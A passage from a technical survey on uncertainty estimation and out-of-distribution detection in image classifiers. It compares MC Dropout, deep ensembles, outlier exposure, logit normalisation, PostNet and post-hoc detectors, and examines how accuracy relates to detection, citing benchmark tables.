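The largest loss, 2.9 points, is on corrupted CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues trained the MC Dropout model with dropout but the single network without it, so the loss could come from training, sampling or both. Another of their models, which combined MC Dropout with a Gaussian process layer, also scored 70.0% on the corrupted pictures, 1.7 points below a model with such a layer and no dropout. Dropout seems to have made these networks more sensitive to corruption. It also made them less overconfident, as MC Dropout's calibration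 error on the corrupted pictures was 0.116, compared with 0.153 for the single network.

In the driving experiments by Postels and colleagues, error detection rose and fell with accuracy. On corrupted street photographs, MC Dropout raised the AUROC for detecting misclassified pixels from 0.815 to 0.846. On simulated scenes, it lowered overlap by 1.2 points and reduced the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.843.

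The 2.7-point gain in vessel segmentation is uncertain. Maganti's test set has only 20 images, and the paper gives three Dice scores for MC Dropout with 30 passes: 0.763, 0.764 and, in the experiment on the number of passes, 0.791. The gap between the last score and the other two is unexplained and about as large as the gain.

Small test sets are a problem in other studies too. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) includes a control that few studies run, a single pass with dropout on, which separates the effect of noise from that of averaging. This pass was more accurate than the pass with dropout off, scoring 98.67% against 97.00% for one network and 95.33% against 93.00% for another. All four figures would fit a test set of 300 images, so the gains would be five and seven images. Switching off random units should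 not normally improve accuracy, so chance is a likely explanation.

### Does MC Dropout detect unfamiliar inputs?

MC Dropout's detection results on CIFAR are mixed. In the 2020 experiments by Liu and colleagues, its AUPR for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 0.971, compared with 0.781 for the single network, but the 0.781 is probably an error. For separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, MC Dropout scored 0.832 and the single network 0.835. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MC Dropout was slightly better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures (0.757 against 0.745) and clearly worse at detecting house numbers (0.832 against 0.882). It raised BERT's AUPR for recognising chatbot requests of unknown types from 0.757 to 0.799, though an ensemble reached 0.862.

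A two-dimensional example from the same paper suggests why averaging can fail to help. Networks trained to separate two flat ovals of points were tested on a distant cluster. MC Dropout and the ensemble were both confident about the cluster because it lay far from the boundary between the classes. Averaging reveals unfamiliar inputs only when the networks extrapolate differently, and here every dropout mask or ensemble member extended the boundary in roughly the same way, so their predictions agreed.

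MC Dropout can still be the best available option on a hard task. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) covers classifiers that identify imagined movements from brain signals, with one type of movement held out as the unfamiliar class. MC Dropout had the highest AUROC of the methods tested, but its median was only 0.60 on one dataset and 0.74 on another.

### Deep ensembles

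A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from a different random seed. Their averaged prediction was more accurate than the single network's in all ten rows of the table, although the gain on the first set of retinal images was within the noise.

Ensembles gain accuracy because their members make different mistakes. If three classifiers were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time. In practice, members mostly misclassify the same pictures. On CIFAR-10, combining ten networks reduced the error rate from 4.0% to 3.4%, which removed about one mistake in seven. If their errors had been independent, it would have removed nearly all of them. The gain was five points on corrupted pictures, which suggests that the members differ more there.

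The masked networks in MC Dropout can differ much less than ensemble members can, because they share one set of weights. At a dropout rate of 0.3, two masks both keep the same 49% of units active, on average. Each mask also weakens the network by removing units, whereas every ensemble member is a complete classifier.

Ensembles usually improve detection too, as they did in the comparisons with DUQ and DDU. But they still fail on hard cases. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that they separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers well but struggled with ImageNet and ImageNet-O.

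The price is computation:

| Method | Networks to train and store | Passes per picture | Time per CIFAR-10 picture | Time per CIFAR-100 picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 3.9 ms | 5.2 ms |
| MC Dropout | 1 | 10 | 27.1 ms | 46.8 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | 38.1 ms | 42.1 ms |

These timings come from Liu and colleagues. MC Dropout needs nine fewer training runs and nine fewer sets of weights than an ensemble, but it is not reliably faster after training. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, which saves time on suitable hardware but not energy.

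The speed of MC Dropout depends heavily on where the dropout layers are. The MC Dropout baseline in *Don't Collapse Your Features* has a single dropout layer, just before the output layer of a ResNet-18. The features are therefore identical in all 20 passes, so an implementation can compute them once and repeat only the last layer, which takes little more computation than a single pass.

### Cheaper ways to average

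Two or three ensemble members may be enough for someone who mainly wants accuracy. In Maganti's experiments, an ensemble of two networks had a Dice score of 0.768 and an ensemble of five had 0.771, though the AUROC for finding wrong pixels rose from 0.803 to 0.833.

Some ensemble methods share most of the weights between members and modify each member only slightly. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. If each member modifies that layer with one vector for the inputs and one for the outputs, it adds 1,024 numbers, or 0.4% of that total. This solves the storage problem, but Liu and colleagues note that such ensembles still need several passes for every prediction.

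Combining the two methods takes more computation. Filos and colleagues trained several dropout networks and sampled from all of them. This gave the highest accuracy in their study, 85.3% on all images and 92.4% after referring half. On images from a hospital population in India, taken with different equipment, the combination reached 87.1% after referral, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary ensemble and 84.1% for MC Dropout.

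Test-time augmentation averages predictions over changes to the image instead of changes to the network. Maganti rotated and flipped each retinal image in six ways, ran the same network on every version, undid the changes in the outputs, and averaged them. This required no extra training.

| Method | Dice | AUROC for wrong pixels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC Dropout, 30 passes | 0.763 | 0.722 | 2.65 |
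| Ensemble of five | 0.771 | 0.833 | 3.90 |
| Test-time augmentation, six versions | 0.768 | 0.881 | 0.86 |

Augmentation detected errors best, even compared with the higher AUROC of 0.838 reported for MC Dropout elsewhere in the same paper. The timings are less trustworthy. A single full pass took 0.08 seconds, so five networks should take about 0.4 seconds, not the reported 3.9. How well augmentation works also depends on the subject. A blood vessel is still recognizable when the image is rotated, but a 6 turned upside down can reasonably be classified as a 9.

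Few of the newer versions of MC Dropout come with the comparison needed to show how they affect accuracy. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) reports 99.25% accuracy on MNIST with 100 passes, and greater uncertainty on noisy digits and on pictures of clothing. It compares the method with two other uncertainty methods, but not with ordinary MC Dropout or a full pass through the same network.

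## Changing the training loss or adding a detector afterwards

To better detect unfamiliar inputs with one pass through one network, a developer can change the training loss or compute an uncertainty score from a trained classifier's outputs or features. The better-known losses usually lower accuracy by less than a percentage point, though some lower it by far more. Scores added after training leave accuracy unchanged unless they alter the network's internal values, and on large datasets they tend to detect unfamiliar inputs better than modified losses do.

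### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its usual pictures together with extra pictures that belong to none of its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a term to the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p_y(x) + λ × [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

Here x is an ordinary training picture with label y, x′ is an outlier, and K is the number of classes. The added term is lowest when the network gives the outlier the same probability for every class. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30, and the term rises to 4.68 if the network gives one class 95% and spreads the rest evenly.

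This term could lower accuracy because outliers and ordinary pictures train the same features. If the outliers include pickup trucks, a CIFAR-10 network learns to be unsure about features that lorries share, and it might misclassify a borderline lorry. The group set λ to 0.5 for images, partly to keep the effect on accuracy negligible, so if the loss of accuracy is small, that is partly by design. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100.

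Hendrycks and colleagues found that the outliers did not have to match the unfamiliar inputs closely. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could detect emojis. Outliers made by distorting pictures with noise did not work, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. But the outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Both CIFAR datasets were drawn from that collection, so it is an unusually convenient source even without the CIFAR pictures themselves.

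Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods. They trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method and made sure no class appeared in both the outlier set and the OOD test sets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Softmax accuracy | Accuracy with outliers | Near OOD AUROC, softmax / outliers | Far OOD AUROC, softmax / outliers |
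|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 0.880 / 0.948 | 0.907 / 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 76.8% | 0.803 / 0.883 | 0.778 / 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | 85.8% | 0.833 / 0.848 | 0.901 / 0.890 |

Outlier exposure lowered test accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points on all three datasets. With only three runs each, the two CIFAR differences are less than two standard errors, but the ImageNet-200 difference is about four. The gain in detection varied much more, and far OOD detection got slightly worse on ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when they resemble the OOD test pictures. Their outliers for CIFAR came from ImageNet, as did one of the two near OOD test sets for CIFAR.

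### Logit normalisation

Multiplying all the logits by the same number greater than one raises a network's confidence without changing the predicted class. Doubling logits of 6, 3 and 0, for example, raises the top probability from 95% to 99.8%. Once the network classifies a training picture correctly, training can therefore keep lowering the cross-entropy loss just by scaling up the logits. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that logits grow this way during training for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which makes the network overconfident about both.

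Their remedy is to divide the logit vector f by its own length during training:

L = −log [exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_k exp(f_k / (τ‖f‖))]

The network can now lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. At test time, the uncertainty score is the ordinary softmax confidence, computed from the unnormalised logits.

A poorly chosen temperature τ is the most obvious risk to accuracy. A vector of ten logits with length one can put the right class at most 1.054 above the others, so at τ = 1 even the best possible prediction has a confidence of only 24% and a large loss. Wei and colleagues warn that a high minimum loss makes training difficult. They used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the largest possible gap by 25 and removes the problem.

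On CIFAR-10, their method raised the average AUROC over six OOD sets from 0.916 to 0.969, and they report that it maintained accuracy. In the OpenOOD benchmark, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet-200, and raised it by 0.3 on the full ImageNet. Far OOD detection improved on all three, most on ImageNet, where the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.915. But the near OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.760 to 0.746.

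### Evidential networks and PostNet

A softmax network that gives two classes 50% each could be looking at an ambiguous picture or at something it has never seen. Evidential networks try to separate these cases by predicting how much evidence there is for each class. They output the parameters α_c of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class c is

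p_c = α_c / α_0, where α_0 = Σ_c α_c

With two classes, parameters of (51, 51) and (1, 1) both give each class a probability of 50%. The large total in (51, 51) indicates a familiar but ambiguous picture, while the small total in (1, 1) indicates an unfamiliar one.

Gillis and Trappenberg date both the original evidential classifiers and a variant called prior networks to 2018. A prior network learns to output a large, arbitrarily chosen α for the correct class and 1 for the others. It also learns to output 1 for every class when the input is an outlier, so training requires a set of outliers as well.

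Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, removed that requirement. Their network, PostNet, compresses each picture into a short list of features z and learns a density q(z|c) for each class. It then computes

α_c = 1 + N_c × q(z|c)

where N_c is the number of training pictures in class c. In CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training pictures per class, a density of 0.02 counts as 100 observations. Each density has to integrate to one, so raising it around the training pictures lowers it elsewhere. Far from all of them, every α is close to 1 and the classes become equally likely.

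The loss for a picture with label y is

L = ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_y) − 0.00001 × H

where H is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which rewards spread-out predictions, and ψ is the digamma function. For large values, ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so the first two terms behave much like ordinary cross-entropy.

PostNet can lose accuracy because learning a density is difficult in a space with many dimensions. Postels and colleagues found that training was stable only with about ten features or fewer, whereas a ResNet-50 normally passes 2,048 to its output layer. PostNet matched softmax on CIFAR-10, at 88.2% accuracy, but reached only 52.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 61.0% for softmax. Postels and colleagues attribute this gap to the small feature space, which is plausible, though they did not vary its size separately from the rest of the method.

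That nine-point loss in accuracy came with no clear improvement in misclassification detection. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, PostNet had an AUROC of 0.743 for detecting its own errors, compared with 0.762 for softmax.

The original PostNet paper reports more favourable results, but it compares PostNet with MC Dropout and prior networks rather than with a plain softmax network. With a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, PostNet reached 84.9% accuracy, MC Dropout 82.8%, and the two prior networks only 64.8% and 27.5%. The prior networks were trained with random noise as outliers, because using the real OOD test set would have been unfair. A better outlier set might well have helped them.

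The same paper also tested whether the density has to be learned together with the classifier. On a dataset with 49 measurements per example and two classes held out as the OOD set, joint training gave an accuracy of 98.0% and an AUPR of 0.887. Training the classifier first and fitting the density afterwards gave 98.4% and 0.718. On this dataset, joint training was 0.4 points less accurate but much better at detecting OOD inputs.

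On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates from PostNet and another evidential network separated right predictions from wrong ones considerably better than those from other methods. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers dropped each network's least certain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest, because both evidential networks were less accurate to begin with.

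### Accuracy costs under one protocol

Zhang and colleagues report that most methods that change training lower accuracy by less than one point. This holds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but on CIFAR-100 seven of the twelve methods lost more. The table shows some of the CIFAR-100 results.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost (points) | Far OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.3% | 0 | 0.778 |
| VOS (generates artificial outliers among the features) | 77.2% | 0.1 | 0.813 |
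| Outlier exposure | 76.8% | 0.4 | 0.814 |
| Confidence branch (adds an output that predicts confidence) | 76.6% | 0.7 | 0.689 |
| Logit normalisation | 76.3% | 0.9 | 0.815 |
| G-ODIN (divides the class scores by a learned confidence term) | 74.5% | 2.8 | 0.857 |
| ARPL (learns a point that represents "not this class") | 70.7% | 6.6 | 0.737 |
| CSI (learns to tell altered copies of pictures apart) | 61.6% | 15.7 | 0.663 |

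Methods that lost more accuracy did not consistently detect unfamiliar pictures better. G-ODIN lost some accuracy and detected them well, but ARPL and CSI lost far more and detected them worse than plain softmax. UDG had the largest loss in the benchmark, 18.3 points on ImageNet-200, and its AUROC was also lower than softmax's on both near and far OOD pictures. Losses this large probably mean that training went badly, because a network with poor features is bad at both classification and detection.

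The loss in test accuracy also varies a great deal between datasets, so the loss on one is a poor guide to the loss on another. G-ODIN lost 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups, lost 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 but 3.4 on ImageNet.

### Four general-purpose losses

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, used the OpenOOD protocol to compare losses that nobody had designed specifically for OOD detection. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses:

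- **Cross-entropy** is the usual −log p_y.
- **Prototype loss** applies cross-entropy to distances. Each class has a prototype m_c, and its probability is proportional to exp(−τ‖f(x) − m_c‖²). A small extra term pulls pictures towards their own prototype.
- **Triplet loss** compares a picture a with a picture p of the same class and a picture n of another class. It equals max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 1), which is zero once n is sufficiently further away than p.
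- **Average precision loss** ranks the pictures in a batch by their score for each class and penalises rankings that place other classes too high. If the two pictures of a class rank first and third, their precisions are 1 and 2/3, so the loss is 1 − 0.83, or 0.17.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Near OOD AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Near OOD AUROC | ImageNet-200 accuracy | Near OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
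| Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 0.882 | 77.1% | 0.809 | 86.7% | 0.835 |
| Prototype | 95.1% | 0.879 | 78.2% | 0.800 | 86.1% | 0.808 |
| Average precision | 94.9% | 0.888 | 77.2% | 0.793 | 86.7% | 0.825 |
| Triplet | 93.6% | 0.889 | 69.0% | 0.770 | 68.1% | 0.744 |

Triplet loss lowered test accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 8.1 on CIFAR-100 and 18.5 on ImageNet-200. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to find when there are many classes. Each triplet includes only one wrong class, so training may rarely compare the pairs of classes the network confuses most. On CIFAR-10, triplet loss detected far-OOD inputs slightly better than cross-entropy, with an AUROC of 0.923 compared with 0.910.

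Two groups could not train DUQ on CIFAR-100. Prototype loss, which also classifies by distance, was a point more accurate than cross-entropy on that dataset, a gap of about four standard errors. Classifying by distance can therefore achieve high accuracy on 100 classes, so DUQ's one-versus-rest loss, moving centroids and gradient penalty are more likely causes of its lower accuracy.

Prototype loss did not improve near OOD detection, but this may be partly because of the choice of score. The group used softmax confidence or entropy, which depend only on the differences between a picture's squared distances to the prototypes. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance would leave the softmax probabilities the same but would change DUQ's score, which uses the distance itself. The comparison also used different scores for different losses, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

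### Detectors for a finished classifier

A post-hoc detector computes an uncertainty score from a classifier that has already finished training. The most common ones use either the logits z or the features h:

- **Maximum softmax probability** is another name for softmax confidence.
- **Energy** is −log Σ_k exp(z_k). Unlike softmax confidence, it depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of (6, 3, 0) and (1, −2, −5) both give a confidence of 95%, but their energies are −6.05 and −1.05, so the second set counts as more unfamiliar.
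- **Mahalanobis distance** is the smallest value of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over the classes, where μ_c is the average of class c's features and Σ is their covariance. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little.
- **Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from h to the closest training features.

None of these affects the predicted class, so they cannot lower test accuracy. The same is true of the density that DDU fits after training.

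Zhang and colleagues applied them to ordinary softmax classifiers. The last two rows are detectors that alter the features before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
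| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No detector is best on every dataset. ASH has the highest scores on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, argue that the right choice depends on how the network arranges its features. They note that Mahalanobis distance, which did badly on ImageNet, becomes much more reliable once the features are normalised. They also trained a model to choose detectors from eight measurements of a classifier's features and weights, without any OOD data. On a new architecture, its shortlists came 55–80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did.

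Post-hoc detectors still have drawbacks that test accuracy does not measure. Nearest-neighbour distance, for example, requires storing about 10 gigabytes of features for ImageNet (2,048 for each of the 1.2 million training pictures), and searching them slows down every prediction.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because a system that declines to answer on every alarm also discards correct predictions. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known ImageNet classes to the ID test set, the near OOD AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other detectors also lost more than 0.10. The detectors often flagged a drawing of a known object as unfamiliar, because they had not learned to ignore changes of style when judging novelty.

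### When a detector changes the prediction

ReAct and ASH can reduce accuracy because they change the features the network uses to compute its logits. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed threshold, on the theory that unfamiliar pictures often produce a few extremely large values. Suppose a picture's two features are 5 and 2, class A's logit is the first feature, and class B's is twice the second. The logits are 5 and 4, so the network predicts A. Capping the features at 3 lowers A's logit to 3 but leaves B's at 4, so the prediction changes to B.

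ASH removes most of the values in a late layer, keeps the largest, and may rescale or simplify them. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) gives 90% as a typical share to remove and reports no noticeable drop in ID accuracy. This suggests that the largest tenth of the values is usually enough to identify the class. Removing more must eventually lower accuracy, because removing all the values would give every picture the same logits and reduce accuracy to chance.

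The system can easily avoid any loss of accuracy by taking the label from the unaltered features and using the altered ones only for the uncertainty score. Both versions share every layer up to the alteration, so only the last few layers have to run twice. The OpenOOD results list identical accuracy for ReAct, ASH and the softmax baseline, which is what this procedure would give.

### Do these scores measure unfamiliarity?

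*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that these detectors cannot be reliable even in principle. Confidence-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure, but a digit classifier is unsure about a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8, even though the scrawl is not OOD, and it may confidently label a photograph of a frog as a digit. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, but an unfamiliar picture can have features close to them, and an unusual picture of a known class can have features far from them.

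Some of the resulting errors are unavoidable. If a tenth of the OOD images have the same feature distribution as the ID images, no score computed from the features can separate that tenth from the ID images better than chance. Even if the score separates the other OOD images perfectly, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

This criticism is sound but limited, and it fits the result by Paplhám's group that the best OOD score compares two densities and ignores the labels. However, an imperfect score can still be useful. With an AUROC of 0.957 on far OOD pictures, ASH can catch many of them, whatever its score measures. The usefulness of an alarm also depends on what the system does with it. Flagging the ambiguous scrawl counts as an error in an OOD benchmark, but a bank that reads handwritten cheques would probably want a person to look at it.

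The criticism also gives no reason to give up accuracy for a different training method. Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure, larger models and estimates of epistemic uncertainty all fail to solve the problem, and that generative models, which estimate the density of the inputs directly, have their own fundamental limitations.

### What is left for training methods

Most papers on new training losses compare them with softmax confidence, which is a weak baseline. Whether changing the loss is more worthwhile than adding a better post-hoc detector depends heavily on the dataset.

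The case for changing the training loss is strongest on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure had AUROCs of 0.948 on near and 0.960 on far OOD pictures, compared with 0.906 and 0.930 for nearest-neighbour distance, but it lowered test accuracy by 0.4 points. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far a picture has been rotated, reached 0.927 on near OOD pictures and was 0.3 points more accurate than softmax, though that difference is within the noise.

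On CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour distance had a far OOD AUROC of 0.824, slightly higher than outlier exposure or logit normalisation, with no loss of accuracy. G-ODIN reached 0.857, but for most purposes a gain of 0.033 doesn't justify losing 2.8 points of accuracy. Outlier exposure was still clearly the best on near OOD pictures, where its outliers resembled part of the test set. Developers who can collect pictures similar to those the system will receive have a good reason to train on them.

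On the full ImageNet, none of the training methods matched ASH on either near or far OOD images. This comparison slightly favors post-hoc detectors, because ASH was chosen as the best of about twenty after seeing the test results. But trying several detectors on validation data takes minutes or hours, while trying several losses means retraining the network each time.

A different loss can also be combined with a post-hoc detector. Wei and colleagues found that logit normalisation improved several detectors, including energy. Zhang and colleagues got the best near OOD result on ImageNet by changing the training pictures instead of the loss. They used AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each picture, and then applied the ASH detector. The AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.822, and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%.

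## Whether more accurate classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs better

Among the image classifiers that people download and use, the more accurate ones usually detect unfamiliar inputs better. But this pattern weakens among the most accurate networks, and some recipes that raise accuracy make detection much worse. If accuracy and detection always rose together, an uncertainty method that lowered accuracy would probably harm detection too. But losing a point of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for better detection if the two can change separately.

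### Evidence that they rise together

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and tested whether they could reject pictures of the rest. For CIFAR-10, for example, a small convolutional network learned six classes, and the other four served as the OOD set. They did the same with digits, house numbers and Tiny-ImageNet, using five splits of the classes each time. They compared ordinary cross-entropy training with two versions of ARPL, the method that learns a point for "not this class". Across these experiments, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 would mean the results lie exactly on a rising straight line.

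Much of that 0.95 may come from differences between the datasets. Digits are easy to classify and unfamiliar digits are easy to reject, while Tiny-ImageNet is hard in both respects. Accuracy and detection would therefore tend to rise together across datasets even if accuracy made no difference to detection within any one of them.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using ImageNet alone. Vaze and colleagues tested several families of networks on two OOD sets, each with 1,000 classes from the full ImageNet collection that were meant to be unfamiliar to the networks. One set was close to the known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories, and the other was further from them. The correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.88 on the close set and 0.63 on the distant one. Among the ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

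One theoretical explanation relies on calibration. With unlimited data, a network that minimises cross-entropy is perfectly calibrated, so a network with a lower test error should be closer to that ideal and have more trustworthy confidence. This is plausible but incomplete, because calibration only describes familiar inputs, and a perfectly calibrated digit classifier can still label a picture of a frog as a 3 with full confidence.

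The group also raised accuracy deliberately, with longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The AUROC for softmax confidence rose from a previously published 0.577 to 0.827 on Tiny-ImageNet, and from 0.677 to 0.901 on CIFAR-10. With the largest logit as the score, this simple baseline performed about as well as ARPL trained with the same improvements. Some of the field's apparent progress probably came from comparing well-trained new methods with a poorly trained baseline.

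Smaller differences in accuracy predicted detection performance much less reliably. On a dataset of bird species, the baseline was only 0.3 points more accurate than ARPL, but its AUROC on the easier OOD set was 0.048 higher. On ImageNet, the baseline was 0.6 points more accurate but slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar classes. Most of the accuracy losses from uncertainty methods are about this size.

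*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* covers 525 networks. For each network, the researchers sorted unfamiliar classes by the network's average confidence in them and built eleven test sets, from easiest to hardest. The networks' rankings by accuracy and by average AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.65, and accuracy was the best predictor of detection performance they found.

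Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation between accuracy and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection fell to 0.34–0.43. Some decline is normal, because correlations tend to shrink when the range of values narrows. But in the same group, the correlation between misclassification detection and OOD detection rose from 0.4–0.5 to 0.54–0.77. Someone choosing among very accurate networks would therefore do better to compare their misclassification detection than their accuracy.

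### What else differs between the networks

The networks in these comparisons differ in much more than accuracy. The ResNets vary in size, and a larger network can learn more features, which may help it both separate the known classes and detect unknown ones. The near-perfect correlation could therefore come from size, in which case lowering one network's accuracy wouldn't necessarily make it a worse detector.

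In their companion study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that accuracy and misclassification detection were strongly correlated within architecture families, positively in some and negatively in others. Misclassification detection improved in larger, more accurate DLA networks but worsened in larger XCiT networks. A correlation over all the networks therefore depends on which families the sample includes.

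Some networks had also seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes during training. In the ImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues, the vision transformer did not follow the general trend. Before its final training on the 1,000 known classes, it had trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which included classes from the OOD sets. The OOD classes in the 525-network study came from the larger collection, so the same problem affects any network in that study that trained on it.

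Most of these results use only softmax confidence as the score. In the 525-network study, replacing it with the largest logit made most networks worse detectors but improved the best vision transformer by 10.6%. The choice of score can therefore change which networks rank best, and thus the correlation between detection and accuracy.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) removed most of these confounders by keeping the architecture and dataset fixed. They tested 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, none designed for OOD detection. The recipes included new augmentations, longer training, self-supervised learning (which learns features without labels) and adversarial training (which uses images altered to fool the network).

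They applied 21 post-hoc detectors to each network and tested them on eight OOD sets. Two sets were near OOD, three were far OOD, and two, MNIST and FashionMNIST, were extremely different from ImageNet. The last contained synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined. The Spearman correlation was 0.38 below that level and −0.082 above it. Over the whole range it was 0.04, which does not show either trend.

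The rise comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks. With unaltered pictures, this training procedure gave 75.9% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.889. The strongest alterations of one type reduced accuracy to 56.2% and AUROC to about 0.74. This is good evidence that heavy adversarial training harms both accuracy and detection, but weaker evidence that accuracy helps detection in general.

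A correlation of −0.082 is very weak, and accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the AUROC rankings. But this figure pools every combination of network and detector, so the large differences between detectors obscure the effect of the recipe. The effect is clearer when each network's AUROC is averaged over all detectors and OOD sets before computing the correlation. For the 26 networks more accurate than the original, these published averages have a rank correlation with accuracy of about −0.5.

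Even that does not mean that accuracy itself harms detection, because recipes with similar accuracy can differ enormously:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 0.895 | 2.7% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 0.841 | 20.4% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18% | 0.873 | 2.2% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 | 18.8% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 0.847 | 8.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 0.757 | 43.8% |
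| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 | 41.3% |

AutoAugment and MixUp have practically the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 0.054. The AUROCs of the two recipes from timm, a popular software library, differ by 0.09, and accuracy doesn't predict that difference either.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found another exception at large scale, where outlier exposure, the best method on standard benchmarks, struggled on their larger one. Krumpl and colleagues cite this work as evidence that accuracy and detection are negatively correlated, but point out that it examined a narrow set of models and missed the rise in detection at lower accuracies.

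### Why MixUp and CutMix can harm detection

MixUp trains on blends of two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each picture covers. This makes it harder for a network to memorise its training pictures, which tends to improve accuracy on new ones.

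Blended labels also discourage high confidence, because enlarging the logits indefinitely no longer lowers the training loss. For a blend that is 70% lorry and 30% ship, the loss is lowest when those two logits differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or only 0.85. Label smoothing also limits the gap, to about 9.1 between the correct class and any other if it spreads 10% of the probability evenly over 1,000 classes.

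The calibration errors suggest that some of these networks became far less confident than their accuracy warrants. TorchVision 2 is right 80.92% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 19.08 points of its 41.3% calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. If a network assigns low confidence to familiar pictures, their scores are more likely to overlap with those of unfamiliar ones.

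Krumpl and colleagues found the same narrowing inside the networks. MixUp reduced the spread and size of the features, and CutMix reduced them slightly more. TorchVision 2, which combines both with label smoothing and other regularisation, had a much larger effect, raising the share of features close to zero to more than a hundred times that in the original network. The accuracy gains show that these compressed features still separate the known classes very well.

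The effect on detection was severe for scores that depend on large logits or features. The table gives false-positive rates (lower is better) at a 95% true-positive rate for separating ImageNet from iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs.

| Recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 17% |
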